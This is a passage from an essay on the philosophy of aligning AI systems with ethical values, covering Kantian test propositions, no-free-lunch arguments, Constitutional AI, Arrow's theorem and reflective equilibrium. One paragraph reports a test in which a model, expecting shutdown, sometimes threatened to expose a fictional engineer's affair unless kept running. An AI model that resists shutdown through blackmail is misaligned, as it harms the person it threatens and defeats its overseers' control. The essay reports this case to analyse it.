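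Kim and colleagues instead propose that ethical theory supply the principles. Each principle yields a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true for a given act to be ethical. Machine learning then helps to find out whether the statement is true, but it does not determine what makes an act ethical.

Their first principle is that people must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way. Let *C* stand for someone's reasons and *A* for the act. The person, *a*, may act on those reasons only if

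◇<sub>*a*</sub> *P*[∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒<sub>*x*</sub> *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)]

The arrow means that *x* takes the reasons to justify the act, *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇<sub>*a*</sub> means "*a* can rationally believe that". In words, *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could act on these reasons while the reasons still held for *a*.

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install better security, and he could no longer get away with it. The test proposition is therefore false and the theft is wrong. Whether shops would do this is a question of fact, which a researcher could settle by asking shopkeepers, without needing their opinions about theft.

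Kim and colleagues say they do not defend their principles in the article, and refer readers to the Kantian tradition, where philosophers derive such principles from what it is to act for a reason. But a principle with an independent defence can still conflict with clear cases. Suppose Ben goes to the gym at six in the morning because it is empty then and he likes to exercise alone. If everyone with those reasons went at six, the gym would be full. Ben's plan fails the test just as the thief's does, yet hardly anyone would call it wrong.

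One can rescue the principle by describing Ben's plan differently. Perhaps he intends to go whenever the gym is empty, and people with that plan would spread out over the day. But the only reason to look for a new description is that the first verdict was plainly mistaken, so people are using the case to correct how they apply the principle.

Another of their principles forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. The driver will hit the pedestrian unless she brakes, but if she does, the second car may run into hers. She can rationally believe that this collision isn't inevitable, even if it is likely, so Kim and colleagues conclude that she must brake. The second car in their example has only one occupant, but by the same reasoning she would have to brake in front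 of a coach with forty passengers and a crash almost certain, because the test doesn't depend on the number of people or the probability. Many people would want to consider that case before programming a car with the principle.

### Choices hidden in the data

A system can also learn from books about ethics, which are full of statements about what people ought to do. Rivelli (2025) argues in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* that this does not close the gap between facts and norms. A language model processes "lying is wrong" as a pattern of words that tends to occur in certain contexts, and the books also contradict each other. Developers who select books that agree have chosen an ethical theory, but if they include everything, nothing in the data determines which theory the system should follow.

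Rivelli's second argument uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. For example, someone trains a system on two verdicts, that Anna ought to return the book she promised to return and that Ben ought to repay his loan. The system then has to predict whether Dev ought to hand over the bicycle that a friend tricked him into promising, and whether Carla ought to keep a promise to help with a robbery. There are four possible pairs of answers. Whatever the system predicts, it will be right about both cases under one pair, one case under two pairs, and neither case under the last. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin.

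A system can go beyond its examples only if someone builds in an assumption about which answers are more likely. Rivelli concludes that people inevitably make ethical choices when they design such a system. In his example, a hospital uses a statistical model to identify high-risk patients. If the hospital labels a patient "high-risk" only when the estimated probability reaches 0.80, it avoids false alarms and saves money but misses more patients in the early stages of an illness.

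Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of missing a sick patient. If the probabilities are accurate and the hospital wants to minimise expected harm, it should raise the alarm when the probability of illness is at least *F*/(*F* + *M*). For this threshold to equal 0.80, *F* must be four times *M*. The hospital would be treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed illness, though perhaps nobody there ever decided that it was.

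However, the theorems prove less than Rivelli needs. They give equal weight to every possible set of answers, including absurd ones in which promises bind only people whose names begin with A. An assumption that rules these out need not be a moral one. It may just be a preference for simple patterns, similar to what a child needs to learn the word "right" from examples. The hospital's threshold is a moral choice because of how it affects patients, not because of the theorems.

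The promise example also applies to methods that try to recover principles from data, such as Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses people's preferences between a system's responses. The verdicts on Anna and Ben fit the principle that people ought to keep all their promises just as well as the principle that they ought to keep promises nobody tricked them into making. Only a case like Dev's can distinguish between them. If the data contain no such case and a method reports the first principle, it does so for some reason other than fit, perhaps because that principle is shorter. Even a principle that reproduces all the preferences only summarizes what those people preferred.

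Rivelli's last argument is that someone has to decide what an abstract norm requires in a particular situation, and he thinks theory alone has no authority to settle this without the people affected by the decision. He counts his principle as confirmed whenever any one of his three arguments applies. That makes the principle hard to refute but also rather weak, because it shows that human choices always enter into a system's values but doesn't help anyone make those choices well.

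### Rules, reasons and conflicts

Developers who write principles down at least make some of their choices visible. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic began doing this in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. Until then, developers had relied mainly on people to rank a model's responses. They trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted the first to produce responses that the second predicted people would rank highly. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic drew the first ones from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses. An AI system then compares pairs of responses by the same principles, and its choices replace the human rankings.

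This method still trains the model on verdicts about cases, but the verdicts now come from the principles, so by Rawls's 1951 argument they cannot test those principles. To find out whether the constitution is mistaken, developers need verdicts from people who did not consult it.

Brophy objects that the constitution in this method is fixed. The developers choose the principles, and if the model applies them with terrible results, the developers change the training but not the principles. He also thinks they offer little justification for the principles beyond having adopted them.

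Anthropic has since changed its approach. BCS's *From compliance to comprehension* quotes the company's account of its newer constitution, which says that its models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". Anthropic wants them to apply broad principles to new situations instead of "mechanically following specific rules". This responds to a familiar problem in the debate about particularism, that any list of rules will eventually be applied to a case its writers did not allow for. Someone who knows the purpose of a rule is more likely to recognise an exception.

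The passage gives a reason for including explanations in the constitution. Models that have the reasons behind its principles should cope better with situations that nobody foresaw, and experiments could test that prediction. Even if it is correct, the reasons may not be good ones, since a company could explain its wishes clearly to a model and still have the wrong wishes. Explaining a principle to the system that has to follow it does not justify the principle to the people who have to live with the system.

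Written principles can also conflict. Many developers want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Brophy notes that these aims are sometimes at odds. A user might ask for an honest opinion of the eulogy she is about to read at her father's funeral. If it is dull and she has ten minutes left, honesty is a reason to tell her so and kindness is a reason not to. The three aims don't rank these reasons, so two people who accept all three could disagree about what the model should do. In 2025, researchers stress-tested model specifications to look for such cases, which a specification leaves open or decides in conflicting ways.

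A model can fail a test even when its specification is sound. Brophy's main example is a simulation in which testers at Anthropic led its model Claude Opus 4 to expect that it would soon be shut down. In some runs the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair unless he kept it running. Brophy takes this to show that the model's principles and its judgements under pressure are out of balance. However, the result gave no reason to revise a principle, because blackmail is wrong on any plausible reading of "harmless". It showed that training had not made the model follow its principles reliably. Testing the principles themselves requires cases in which the model follows them and the result still seems wrong.

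### Whose judgements count

When people disagree about whether a value specification gives the right result in a case, developers have to decide whose judgement should lead to a revision. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) recommend talking about the "values" of AI systems instead of their "ethics", partly because values always belong to someone, so anyone who uses the word has to say whose they are. The recommendation is useful against developers who present their own preferences as ethics. Kim and colleagues would object that it gives up the second sense of "values", in which a principle may deserve acceptance regardless of who holds it.

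Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, takes a position between these two. He treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard, because preferences can rest on misinformation or have adapted to oppression. A population's strong support for a discriminatory policy, for example, does not make the policy just. In Neuman's view, every training method therefore contains a political philosophy, whether or not its designers have noticed, because they have decided who ranks the responses and whether the result should reflect average opinion, expert judgement, basic rights or the interests of the most vulnerable.

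Counting everyone's preferences equally does not avoid the decision. Neuman cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy several conditions that all seem reasonable. A well-known example with three raters and three responses shows the kind of trouble that arises:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
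| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever response the developers choose, a majority prefer another one. The developers can add a rule to choose among the three, but they cannot determine which rule to add from the raters' preferences.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people aligning AI systems with human values should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than first trying to identify the one true morality. This makes the task more manageable, because people who disagree about religion or the good life may still agree on fair terms for living together, although they can also disagree about what is fair.

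Neuman shows how this happens even when everyone reasons impartially. Rawls concluded that people in his original position, who do not know their own place in society, would give priority to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device and arrived at utilitarianism. Suppose there are two societies of ten people. In the first, nine people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 1. In the second, everyone has 8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten can expect 9.1 in the first society and 8 in the second, so a chooser who maximises expected welfare picks the first. A chooser who looks at the worst position picks the second, because the worst-off person has 8 there and only 1 in the first. Both choose impartially, without knowing their own place, but they treat the risk of a bad place differently.

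Neuman asks whether language models could provide a new kind of impartial standpoint. Rawls sought impartiality by removing information about people's identities. A language model has no class, nationality or childhood of its own, and is trained on text by people with many different identities. Neuman calls this a possible "view from everywhere". He suggests testing whether a model's verdicts stay the same when the experimenter swaps the social groups in a case and changes nothing else.

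That would be a good test of one kind of bias, but a model with bad principles could pass it by applying them to everyone. Neuman also acknowledges that a model might instead seem impartial because it averages the opinions in its training data, or because its developers rewarded it for a calm tone and for recommending compromise. He calls the second possibility the main danger, because a single moderate answer can hide that people hold several incompatible views. A model's training data also contain far more from some groups than from others, so "everywhere" is an exaggeration.

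### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

Brophy proposes that developers should use wide reflective equilibrium to decide what goes into a specification. He thinks they already follow something like it without planning to. They begin with a mass of unreliable human opinion in the training data, filter it, formulate principles, look for cases where things go wrong, and make adjustments. The table gives the main parts of his comparison.

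| In wide reflective equilibrium | In the development of a language model |
|---|---|
| Initial moral judgements | Raw training text and unprompted feedback from users |
| Considered judgements | People's rankings of responses, selected examples, first drafts of a constitution |
| Moral principles | The constitution, the goals of training, the model's settled patterns of behaviour |
| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, psychology, but also constitutions and instructions to the model |

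The constitution appears in three of the four rows, which is a problem because it cannot give itself independent support. Daniels added background theories so that principles could gain support from elsewhere, and Brophy repeats the requirement that these theories have independent evidence. If developers draft a principle, train a model on it, and then find that the model's behaviour fits the principle, the agreement shows that the training worked but gives the principle no independent support.

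Brophy acknowledges limits to his comparison. In wide reflective equilibrium, a person examines beliefs and changes them for reasons. He thinks a language model has outputs and parameters instead of beliefs and commitments, so the designers have to do the reflecting. Their aims also differ, since a company may want safe behaviour and no scandals more than justified moral beliefs. He still thinks that a good procedure can make a specification easier to defend, and that regulators should examine how developers arrive at one as well as how the finished model behaves.

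Brophy's procedure for revising a constitution has four stages. The developers first collect provisional principles from experts, legal documents and the public, whose input Anthropic has already experimented with. They then ask a wide range of people how an AI system should behave in specific scenarios. Next they compare the principles and the verdicts with ethical theories, law and research on cognitive bias. Finally they resolve conflicts by changing whichever side has less support, which may mean giving up a principle in the constitution. He also suggests an automatic score that would warn developers when a model's judgements drift from its principles, though he worries that it would reduce complicated moral theories to crude measurements.

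The second stage is the most valuable addition, provided that the people who judge the scenarios have not read the constitution first, because their verdicts could then conflict with it. Kelly and McGrath pointed out that under reflective equilibrium in general, a person who starts with terrible judgements may end up with a coherent set of terrible principles. The procedure does not remove this difficulty. Consulting many different people makes it less likely that they all start with the same mistake, but also less likely that they will reach a single equilibrium.

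Brophy accepts that different groups may produce different constitutions, and recommends experimenting with several at once to see how far they converge. Where they do not, a company that offers one model to everyone has to choose between them or look for terms that all the groups can accept. A company that offers several models has to decide which groups may have their own constitution, and whether one group's constitution may permit what another group believes violates its members' rights. In response, Brophy proposes including more people in the deliberation, especially from marginalised communities, and perhaps settling some choices democratically. A vote would establish what most participants want, but the minority may still have a justified complaint, as Neuman's example of a popular discriminatory policy shows.
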